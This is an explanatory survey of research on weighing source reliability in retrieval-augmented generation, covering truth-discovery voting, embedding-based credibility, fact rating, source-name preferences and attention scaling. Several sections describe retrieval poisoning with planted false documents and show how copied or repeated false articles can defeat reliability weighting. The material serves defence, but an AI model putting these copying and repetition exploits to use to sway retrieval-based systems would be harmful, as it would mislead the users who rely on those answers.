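Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), the system that Hwang and colleagues built, brings truth discovery to language models. Before the system goes into use, the operator turns claims in the documents into questions. A page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, yields the question "What causes COVID-19?" Nobody has to know the answers. The system then works through these steps:

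1. The retriever searches each source's documents separately, and the model answers the question from that source alone or replies "I don't know".
2. A second program, AlignScore, measures how well the documents support the answer. If the support is too weak, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know".
3. A language-inference model groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
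4. Each source adds its weight *v* to its answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. All weights are 1 in the first round, so this is a plain majority vote.
5. The system re-estimates each source's reliability *w* as the share of its answers that match the winners. Replies of "I don't know" do not count.
6. Each source gets the new weight *v* = *N* · *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and the system returns to step 4 until the weights settle.

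Step 2 includes the check because a model often fails to follow the instruction to use only the documents. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B irrelevant documents with trivia questions, it still answered correctly 26% of the time, presumably from memory, and gave a made-up answer another 23%. The check cut each figure to between 4% and 5%. Without it, a source with nothing on the subject gets credit or blame for answers from the model's memory. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that had few relevant documents, leaving out the check lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

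The formula in step 6 comes from Li and Yu. If the true accuracies were known and the raters were independent, the best weight for a rater would be

ln[(*L* − 1) · *w* / (1 − *w*)]

where *L* is the number of possible labels and all labels are equally common. A rater who guesses at random is right with probability 1/*L* and gets a weight of 0. Better raters get positive weights and worse ones get negative weights, so their votes count against the labels they choose. The trouble with the logarithm is that it grows without limit as *w* approaches 1. A source that happened to match the winners on a handful of questions would overrule all the others. Li and Yu therefore use *L* · *w* − 1, which is also 0 for a guesser but never exceeds *L* − 1.

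Open questions have no fixed list of labels, so Hwang and colleagues replace the number of labels, *L*, with the number of sources, *N*, because *N* sources can give at most *N* different answers.

### An example with four sources

Source A answers five questions correctly. Source B answers the first four correctly and does not address the fifth. Sources C and D are often wrong, and they give the same false answer to the fifth question.

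| Question | A | B | C | D | Winner of the plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong, but not the same as C | Right |
| 5 | Right | Silent | Wrong | Wrong, the same as C | Wrong |

The plain vote gets the fifth question wrong by two votes to one. The system doesn't detect the error, so it marks A down for disagreeing and credits C and D for being in the majority. With four sources, the weight is 4*w* − 1.

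| Source | Answers that match the winners | *w* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the second vote on question 5, the right answer wins with A's weight of 2.2 against 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 for the false answer. A now matches the winners on all five questions, C on one and D on two, so their weights become 3.0, −0.2 and 0.6. The right answer then leads on question 5 by 3.0 to 0.4, and further rounds change nothing. The estimates of *w* equal the true reliabilities. C and D lost because they had made separate mistakes on the first four questions, where A and B outvoted them.

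The correction depends on the rescaling in step 6. If *w* itself were the weight, the false answer would win by 1.0 to 0.8. The correction also depends on *N*. If a fifth source is added that has no answer to any of the five questions, the weight becomes 5*w* − 1 and the second vote on question 5 is tied at 3.0. In a database of 1,000 sources, the false answer would win by 998 to 799. Hwang and colleagues note that an operator can limit *N* to a manageable size, but the example shows that the choice of *N* can change an answer.

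### Consulting only the best relevant sources

Once the weights have settled, RA-RAG answers a user's question by querying sources one at a time, from most to least reliable. It skips any source that yields "I don't know", stops when four have yielded an answer, and chooses among those answers by weighted vote. This avoids querying every source, which would take 1,000 calls to the language model if there were 1,000 sources.

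Hwang and colleagues tested the shortcut with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. With 1,000 sources, the shortcut cut the average number of calls from 1,000 to fewer than nine and lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%. When the system used the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant, accuracy was 68.9%.

Estimating reliability beforehand is slower. For 1,000 sources it took nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor, almost all of it spent generating the answers, and the operator must repeat it from time to time. If an account is hacked, it keeps its previous weight until the next update.

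### How well the estimates worked

For the main experiments, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources whose reliability they could set. They used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase true documents and write false ones. On average, each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to test the answers, and averaged the results of ten random trials.

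One experiment used four to nine sources, whose reliabilities varied continuously around an average of 0.6. RA-RAG was more accurate than plain voting, and its advantage over the other methods grew with more sources. Its accuracy was close to that of a weighted vote that used the true reliabilities.

A harsher experiment had nine sources, each of which was right either 90% or 10% of the time. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

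| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote with known reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting sources by their estimated reliability worked about as well as weighting them by their true reliability. Weighting gave no gain over a plain vote when only one source was bad, and a gain of 23 points when seven were. Many of the remaining errors were ones that no weighting could fix, because no good source had an answer. When only two sources are good and each lacks an answer to 40% of the questions, both lack an answer to 16% of them.

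Agreement could expose seven bad sources out of nine because the bad sources chose their wrong answers independently. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote nine different wrong answers, and each source that was due to be wrong picked one at random. On an average question with seven bad sources, the right answer therefore got about 1.5 votes, while 3.9 votes for wrong answers were scattered over nine alternatives. The experiments included no copying or collusion. If the bad sources had all given the same wrong answer, it would have received nearly four votes and won the first round.

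Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real sources. Two were politicians, tested using claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, and the third was an X account that posts breaking news. The system turned each claim into a question of the form "Is it true that …?" and compared the source with the top 20 results from Google News.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True share | Claims judged correctly |
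|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| News account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The order is right and the figures are fairly close. But a Google News search for a politician's claim can return fact-checkers' own articles about it, so the method may have relied on fact-checkers more than the word "agreement" suggests. The researchers acknowledge that it works best for news that is widely fact-checked and is hard to apply to specialised topics. They attribute the lower accuracy for the account on X to a lack of other sources on very recent events.

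They then resampled the account's posts so that the true share ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and found a correlation of 0.991 between estimated and true reliability. A high correlation does not show that the estimates are accurate. A judge who labels 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims correctly would give a source with true share *p* an estimate of 0.2 + 0.6*p*. These estimates fall on a straight line, so the correlation would be 1, yet a source that is right 90% of the time would get only 0.74. The method can probably rank such sources, but operators cannot yet rely on its estimates as probabilities.

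### Scoring documents by their neighbours

RA-RAG needs a history for each source. A page from an unknown site has none, so some methods use only the documents retrieved for the current question. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each document by its similarity to the others.

Their method treats each document's embedding, the kind of number list that neural retrievers compare, as a point in space. It then imagines a perfectly true document at an unknown point, with the retrieved documents scattered around it. A document's credibility is 1 divided by its expected squared distance from that point. Nobody can measure this distance directly, but three documents are enough to work it out. If the documents deviate from the truth independently, the expected squared distance between any two of them is the sum of their distances from the true document. For documents *i*, *j* and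 *k*, that gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for *i* is

distance of *i* from the truth = ½(δ*ij* + δ*ik* − δ*jk*)

where δ*ij* is the squared distance between *i* and *j*. (The published equation omits the brackets, but the derivation requires them.) If *i* and *j* are 2 apart and *k* is 6 from each of them, then *i* and *j* are each 1 from the truth and *k* is 5 from it. Their credibility scores are 1, 1 and 0.2.

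Adila and colleagues repeat the calculation with several embedding models to reduce noise. They pass the scores to the language model either by adding labels to the prompt or by changing the model's attention. With Mistral 7B and labels in the prompt, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one document, and from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. With Gemma 7B, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 26.6% to 22.6%.

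Most of the weak documents in these tests were distractors that lacked the answer. A false document on the right subject is harder to detect than one on another subject, which lies far from the rest. In a further test on PopQA, the researchers replaced the right answer in some documents with another word of the same kind, such as one city for another, which moves a document very little. As the share of altered documents rose, the distances within the altered group and within the genuine group became more alike, and the scores no longer distinguished the two groups.

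### Scoring facts from the model's memory

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts because one page can mix true and false statements. In one test question, the system must name the cartoon character, created in 1934, that the University of Oregon was allowed to use for its mascot after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but the researchers planted a document that names Mickey Mouse.

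Their system first has a language model break every document into three-part facts, much like those in Google's project. Another model rates each fact from 0 to 10. The combined score is

*R* = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility

with α set to 0.4, the value that gave the best balance in tuning. If both terms run from 0 to 1, a fact with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 scores 0.48, and one with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9 scores 0.82. The system then links high-scoring facts into chains, here from Harris's deal to Donald Duck and from Donald Duck to 1934, and the model answers from the chains.

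The rating model is instructed to judge a fact's credibility from its "internal knowledge, reasoning, and inference", without comparing it with the other documents. Ten planted copies of the Mickey Mouse story would therefore be rated no higher than one. But this method requires the rating model to have enough knowledge of the subject already, and people use retrieval largely for subjects where the model lacks it. Hwang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier system that also rated documents from a model's memory.

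ReliableRAG's accuracy depends heavily on the ratings. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, planting one document per question cut ordinary RAG's share of exactly correct answers from 49.9% to 19.3%. ReliableRAG reached 53.4% when Jiang and colleagues supplied ideal ratings, 10 for Wikipedia and 1 for planted documents, and 40.3% with model-produced ratings. Discarding documents with low ratings gave 38.6%, so most of the protection came from having ratings rather than from how ReliableRAG used them. Its lead over discarding documents was larger on two other sets of multi-step questions, at 4 and 6.5 points.

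Rating facts one by one was also less accurate than rating whole documents. A randomly chosen genuine document outscored a randomly chosen planted one about 86% of the time, compared with 67% for facts. Random guessing would give 50%. Some of the gap arises because the test counted every fact from a planted document as false, even though planted documents also contain true sentences. But the rating model also has less information to use when a fact is taken out of context.

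### When sources copy one another

RA-RAG and CrEst both assume that sources make their mistakes independently, which is false when one site copies another. Consider five sites and ten questions. All five sites answer eight questions correctly. On the other two, three of the sites repeat the same false article, while the remaining two sites did their own research and are right. The first vote on each disputed question goes three to two for the false answer. RA-RAG then estimates reliability from the winners, with a weight of 5*w* − 1:

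| | True reliability | Estimate after the first vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two independent sites | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Each of the three copying sites | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4 |

The system now rates the copying sites as always correct and the accurate sites as wrong a fifth of the time. The false answer wins the second vote 12 to 6. Every later round gives the same result, and the operator sees only that the weights have converged.

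Li and Yu prove that, with enough independent raters, plain voting gets almost everything right if the raters' average accuracy is above 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of possible answers, and almost everything wrong if it is below. Reweighting starts from that vote, and they warn that it can settle on a poor solution. This is more likely when bad sources all give the same false answer, because the vote is then effectively between two answers instead of ten, and an average accuracy of 28% (as in the simulation with seven bad sources out of nine) is no longer enough.

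CrEst handles copies even worse. Two word-for-word copies are at a distance of 0 from each other. If a third document is 6 away from both, the formula puts each copy at ½(0 + 6 − 6) = 0 from the truth, which makes its credibility infinite. Adila and colleagues accept that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare and cite a study from 2016. Since then it has become cheap to produce a hundred pages that make the same claim. (Repetition can also sway a language model directly, without any scoring.)

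One remedy is to anchor the estimates to questions with verified answers. Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every source at 0.8 as in their ordinary version. This reduced the average squared error of the method's probabilities for facts from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so the result probably overstates the improvement, and it could verify or refute only 26% of the extracted facts. Even so, a modest number of known answers seems to help a great deal compared with relying on the initial vote.

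Anchoring does not correct for copying, however. Suppose the operator verifies all ten answers in the example, so that the system has the true reliabilities of 1.0 and 0.8. The accurate sites then have a weight of 4 each and the copying sites 3 each. The next time the three copying sites repeat a false article, its claim still wins 9 to 8, because the system counts one article three times.

The other remedy is to detect the copying and give the three sites a single shared vote, which in this case would lose 3 to 8. Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying, because independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error. This too requires some verified answers, since a shared mistake that has won the vote looks like a shared truth. Copy detection is also hard to scale. Dong and colleagues left it out of their system because nobody had made it work for billions of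 web sources.

An operator with a smaller collection can at least merge passages with nearly identical wording before the vote. This catches reprinted agency reports and scraped pages, but not paraphrases. A language model can paraphrase one false article as easily as GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the true documents for RA-RAG's tests. Breaking news is harder still, because every page on the subject may come from a single original report, with no second source to check it against.

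## How models weigh sources when no score is supplied

Many RAG systems never compute a reliability score. They pass the retrieved passages to the model with a site's name or web address attached, and the model favours some names over others because of associations it formed in training. Researchers measure such a source preference by keeping the content fixed, changing only the name and recording how far the answer moves. ("Preference" here means a pattern in the outputs, whatever may or may not lie behind it.)

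### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test, on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings, products and events, and attributed them to fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. A model therefore could not resolve a conflict using training data about the subject or about a particular newspaper.

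In one pair, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and agree on everything except her date of birth. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives 14 August 1987, and a social media user gives 15 October 1986. The model has to answer A or B, and the researchers read off the probability it assigns to each letter. They do this once with the sources named and once without, and subtract:

source preference = *P*(A with sources named) − *P*(A without sources)

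Suppose a model gives the registry's date a probability of 60% without the source names and 72% with them, a preference of +12 points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probabilities are 38% and 48%, a preference of +10 points, so the average preference for the registry is 11 points. The difference between 60% and 38% comes from a tendency to choose whichever table comes first, which the subtraction removes. In the second order, the model still chooses the user's date when the names are included, so a positive score means that the names made the registry's date more likely, even if they didn't change the answer.

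All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of them ranked both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). The models' combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. This order stayed the same when the researchers changed the instructions and the answer labels. When the prompt no longer drew attention to sources, the effects were smaller, and models did not consistently favour a claim because it named an individual as its source.

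The models also favoured newspapers with a high stated circulation and social media accounts with many followers. To check that the models were not just responding to large numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

### Few models declined to answer

Without source names, nothing in the two tables shows which birth date is right, so the sensible response is to abstain. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without source names. These are the other six:

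| Model | Probability of abstaining, no sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Naming the sources changed the response rate by at most 3 points for nine of the 13 models. For the other four, it changed by about 10 to 14 points, rising in two and falling in two. For most models, source names affected which answer they chose but had little effect on whether they answered. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 models.

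### Repetition outweighs the better source

The preference for government sources is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media claims presented in three ways, and measured how far each presentation shifted the models' original preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
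| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

Every model favoured the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even if both came from one user. When the claim appeared in a single table that named two users, the models continued to favour the government source. Their apparent preference for the majority is therefore mostly a response to repeated text. Telling the models that "simple repetition" should not influence them reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned fully to its original ranking.

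The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, with Gemma 3 4B. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw each conflict without repetition. The copy in training, the student, saw it both with and without, and had to match the teacher's probabilities each time:

loss = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

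Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government source from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. Against social media, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

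The student learns to reproduce the teacher's preferences, including any mistaken ones. In this experiment, the operator could also have deleted the duplicate tables. The researchers did not test paraphrases or partial copies, which are the harder cases.

Even the way an operator splits documents can create a repetition effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Using four records made the answer the words supported 10 to 33 points more probable in four small models. Combining passages from four separate sources into one record made the answer they supported 9 to 32 points less probable. A long page that a RAG system splits into four passages may therefore influence an answer more than a short page that fits into one. In a further test with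 fictional products, the effect varied in size between models and sometimes reversed.

Some newer models can discount copied reports when the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models scenarios that traced every report to an original record. Repeating a report changed Qwen 3.5 27B's choices by only 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same record changed them by 5.7. Giving the second speaker a separate record changed them by 58.7 points. Web pages seldom identify their sources this clearly, so a model reading search results may be unable to tell copied reports from independent ones.

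### Declared preferences and actual ones

Asking a model which sources it prefers does not always reveal which ones it favours in its answers. Schuster and colleagues put questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" to the same 13 models, without any conflicting facts. They compared the replies with each model's behaviour on 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the direction of the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, or about one in five, the model significantly favoured one source in its answers and the other when asked. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but their stated preference was the opposite.

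Models also agree more when asked to rank sources than they do in their behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between models was 0.77 for their stated rankings and 0.59 for the rankings shown by their behaviour. Yang and Menczer collected their ratings of news sites through direct questions, so those ratings may overstate how similarly models treat sources in practice.

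*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch with real outlets, journals and shops. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but it favoured those with more when it chose between articles. The researchers conclude that an audit has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

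A model can also correctly identify the better source and then ignore it. Zhang and colleagues use scenarios in which two sources disagree, and one has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swap the two records and change nothing else. A model guided by the records would reverse its choice every time, a change of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
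|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

These models understood the records about equally well, so a test of understanding would not have shown the difference between them. Changing the prompt can strengthen a weak response in some models. Restating the facts in the prompt raised the effect in Qwen 3.5 27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and organising them and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same changes barely altered the effect in the 9-billion-parameter version.

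### News brands in screenshots

Models that read images respond to a newspaper's name or logo at the top of the page. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) put the mastheads of eight real outlets on screenshots of neutral news articles. They asked each vision-language model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". For Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, the log-odds were +6.32 for The New York Times (a 99.8% chance of "Yes") and −4.59 for the National Enquirer (about 1%). A logo without the name also produced a ranking by reputation.

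The layout changed along with the masthead. The four highly rated outlets had a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one, and the researchers' check showed that the model treated the broadsheet layout as more credible. Layout cannot explain the whole range of scores, however, because scores within the tabloid group still ran from +1.48 for the Daily Mail to −4.59.

Liao and Cao used activation patching to find where the model forms this judgement. They copied the model's internal state at one layer from a run with the Daily Mail masthead into a run with the National Enquirer masthead, then checked whether the verdict moved towards the Daily Mail's. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the model's layers and began to shift the verdict at layer 19 of 28. Liao and Cao place the judgement at layers 19 to 21, and found it at about the same relative depth in InternVL3 8B,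 a model from another family.

The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's professional ratings. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect. The model overrated the Daily Mail, placing it above the Daily Mirror, which the professional raters ranked higher. Liao and Cao call the model's associations "mostly-warranted", with local errors.

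The researchers also report that brand counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of an article's evidence. An article with anonymous sources and sensational wording scored +1.58 when it came from a respected outlet, while a well-sourced version from a poorly rated outlet scored −1.00. They interpret this as deference to the brand over the evidence, but the question was about the *news source*, and a careful human reader would also answer it largely from the brand. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the brand. A stricter test would be to ask the model whether a particular claim in the article is true.

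### From relevance to the appearance of rigour

Research on what persuades models began with the text of the evidence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web paragraphs on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph supporting "Yes" and one supporting "No", and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph.

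Wan and colleagues found that a paragraph's relevance to the question had the most influence on whether models sided with it. Adding a line that said the text was about the question made models side with a paragraph more often, while adding scientific references or making the tone neutral had no effect or a negative one. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since its choices did not correlate strongly with the similarity between question and paragraph. There was also little relation between the paragraphs that models rated as convincing and those they sided with. The models saw no web addresses, so these results concern only the writing and don't show how the models would have treated the publishers.

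Later work has confirmed that gap between ratings and choices, but the finding that signs of rigour hardly matter does not hold in general. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. A lone dissenter had little influence when it gave no support for its claim, but became the dominant source when it added a plausible description of methods and some statistics.

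In the thread, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. One message reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, from a sample of 2,400. That interval is 0.06 points wide, but it should be about 3.5. When shown such a claim alone, every model identified the error at least 95% of the time. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models did respond to whether the method suited the subject.

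This may reflect a change in the task as much as a change in the models. Wan and colleagues edited web paragraphs used to answer yes-or-no questions, while Pradhan and Goley asked for a number and gave one source a detailed method. A checklist of the exact errors came close to making GPT-5.4 distrust only the impossible statistics, so Pradhan and Goley are too pessimistic when they write that no prompt achieved this. On a scale where 1 means adopting the dissenter's estimate, the checklist lowered the weight of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. But somebody has to know beforehand which errors to list.

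Source names still influence newer models doing real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They first identified each model's preferred and avoided websites from choices between items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Swapping the site labels on otherwise identical items also changed the choices, so the name itself had an effect.

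### A useful default or a bias towards prominence

The case for these preferences is that a source's identity is evidence of its reliability. A civil registry records births, whereas whoever runs an anonymous account has no obvious way of knowing Sarah Kim's birthday. Preferences can also adapt to the subject. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Exposure alone does not explain the rankings. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high.

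Song and colleagues' experiments suggest how a model could acquire such a default. They trained three models on choices between products from made-up shops. In 80% of the pairs, the better product came from the same shop. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. Agents also used a shop's reputation to fill in missing information, assuming that a preferred shop was cheap when no price appeared. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested.

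Models should set such a default aside when they have better information, but they often don't. The agents in Song and colleagues' searches passed over better items because of their source. The circulation test is direct evidence of a bias towards prominence, since the newspapers were invented and differed only in the size of their readership. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, as Google's researchers found when popular gossip sites scored badly on their facts. A small, accurate site therefore starts at a disadvantage that instructions may not remove. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the models' choices barely changed and sometimes became more skewed.

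On present evidence, models' source preferences are a defensible way to break ties between otherwise equal claims, but a poor substitute for a reliability score. An operator cannot inspect them like a table of scores, and a few extra copies of a claim can reverse them. It is also unknown how much they improve accuracy, because the conflicts that Schuster and colleagues tested have no true answer. The researchers decline to recommend their ranking as a standard, noting that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account.

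## Giving the reliability score to the model

A reliability score affects an answer only when some part of the system uses it. Reranking uses it to reorder the passages, and weighted voting uses it after the model has answered from each source separately. Four other methods change what the model reads or how it processes the text. The last column of the table concerns closed models, which outsiders can query but whose internals are private.

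| Route | What the operator supplies | What changes | Extra cost | Closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | A score for each passage and a minimum | Which passages the model receives | Almost none, and the input gets shorter | Yes |
| Label in the prompt | A word or number beside each passage | The text the model reads | A few words per passage | Yes |
| Training | Thousands of labelled examples | The model itself | Data and computing time | Only if the owner offers training |
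| Attention scaling | A score for each passage | The weight the model gives to each passage's words | Set-up time and special software | No |

### Cut-offs and labels

With a cut-off, software deletes every passage that scores below a fixed minimum, so the model never receives the home-remedies blog. A list of approved publishers excludes other sources before the search begins. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a curated collection lets a service trust its sources but "cannot cover every question", whereas open web search finds material of uneven quality on almost anything.

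A cut-off can also delete the passage that holds the answer, so Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, kept every passage and put a label such as "Low credibility of text" in front of it. They compared labelling with deletion on seven models that had not been trained to use labels, and labelling was not consistently better. On news questions with out-of-date articles among the results, deletion did better for all seven. ChatGPT, for example, answered 76.9% correctly with deletion, 67.3% with labels and 57.9% with neither. On questions with fake news among the results, labels did better for six of the seven, and ChatGPT answered 40.8% correctly with labels, 29.1% with deletion and 23.1% with neither.

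The fake-news result is surprising because deleting the fakes should leave only the genuine article. But the researchers' labelling rule also gives a genuine article a low label if it is old or matches the question poorly, so the cut-off may have deleted some genuine articles too.

Whether a reliability score helps depends on the model. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models four Wikipedia passages and one planted passage that argued for a wrong answer, each with a reliability score from 0 to 10. Correct scores (10 for the Wikipedia passages, 1 for the planted one) raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 36.8% to 53.5%. The same scores lowered the older Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1%.

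More detailed labels do not help. When Pan and colleagues replaced their three levels with scores from 0 to 9, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Having the model judge reliability itself has achieved little so far. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when the model assessed the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answers.

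### Training a model to heed labels

Because untrained models used the labels unevenly, Pan and colleagues trained models to use them, a method they call Credibility-aware Generation (CAG). They took about 15,000 examples, mostly questions with documents, and had a retriever label each document or sentence as high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 was given the question, the labelled text and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. They then trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce such explanations. The training labels measured only relevance, so the models learned to follow a label regardless of what it measured.

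For the tests, the researchers worked out each label from relevance *R*, the article's age *T* and the source's reliability *S*, with *R* and *S* on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

label = min(max(*R* − floor(*T* / threshold), 1), *S*)

The floor function rounds down. If the threshold is one month, a highly relevant article that is five weeks old drops from 3 to 2. If it comes from an unreliable source (*S* = 1), its label is 1. Taking the minimum prevents high relevance from making up for a poor source, which can happen when a system multiplies the two scores.

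With labels in the prompt, the untrained Llama 2 7B answered 48.6% of the out-of-date news questions and 21.3% of the fake-news questions correctly. The CAG version reached 82.6% and 44.2%. A control model, trained on similar material without labels or explanations, reached 58.9% and 38.3%, so ordinary training accounts for most of the gain on fake news.

Some of the rest may come from practice in reasoning about the labels, but models can also be prompted to reason this way. Without special training, ChatGPT reached 80.6% and 45.0% when prompted to analyse each document's content and credibility first. The same instruction lowered Llama 2 13B's score on out-of-date news from 52.0% to 47.8%. Training therefore seems most useful for models too weak to follow the instruction.

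### Scaling attention

Deng and colleagues wanted a method that needs no training. Their Credibility-aware Attention Modification (CrAM) works on the model's attention heads, components that give each word of the input a weight as the model processes the text. The weights in each head sum to 1. CrAM first rescales the passages' scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

*s̄* = (*s* − min) / (max − min)

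It then multiplies the attention *A* on each word by the rescaled score of its passage, and divides by the total so that the weights again sum to 1:

*A*\* = *A* · *s̄* / Σ(*A* · *s̄*)

Words outside the passages, such as those in the question, have an *s̄* of 1. Suppose one head gives half its attention to the ice blog, which scores 1 out of 10, and less to the hospital page, which scores 9.

| Part of the input | *A* | *s* | *s̄* | *A* · *s̄* | *A*\* |
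|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and instructions | 0.2 | none | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ice blog | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital page | 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The blog loses all its weight in this head but can still influence the answer through others, because CrAM alters only some heads. To choose them, the researchers gave the model questions with a planted passage and measured the probability of the planted wrong answer. They then altered one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far that probability fell. The choice matters because altering all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%. Ten questions were enough for a usable ranking, and the set-up took less than 43 minutes on one graphics processor.

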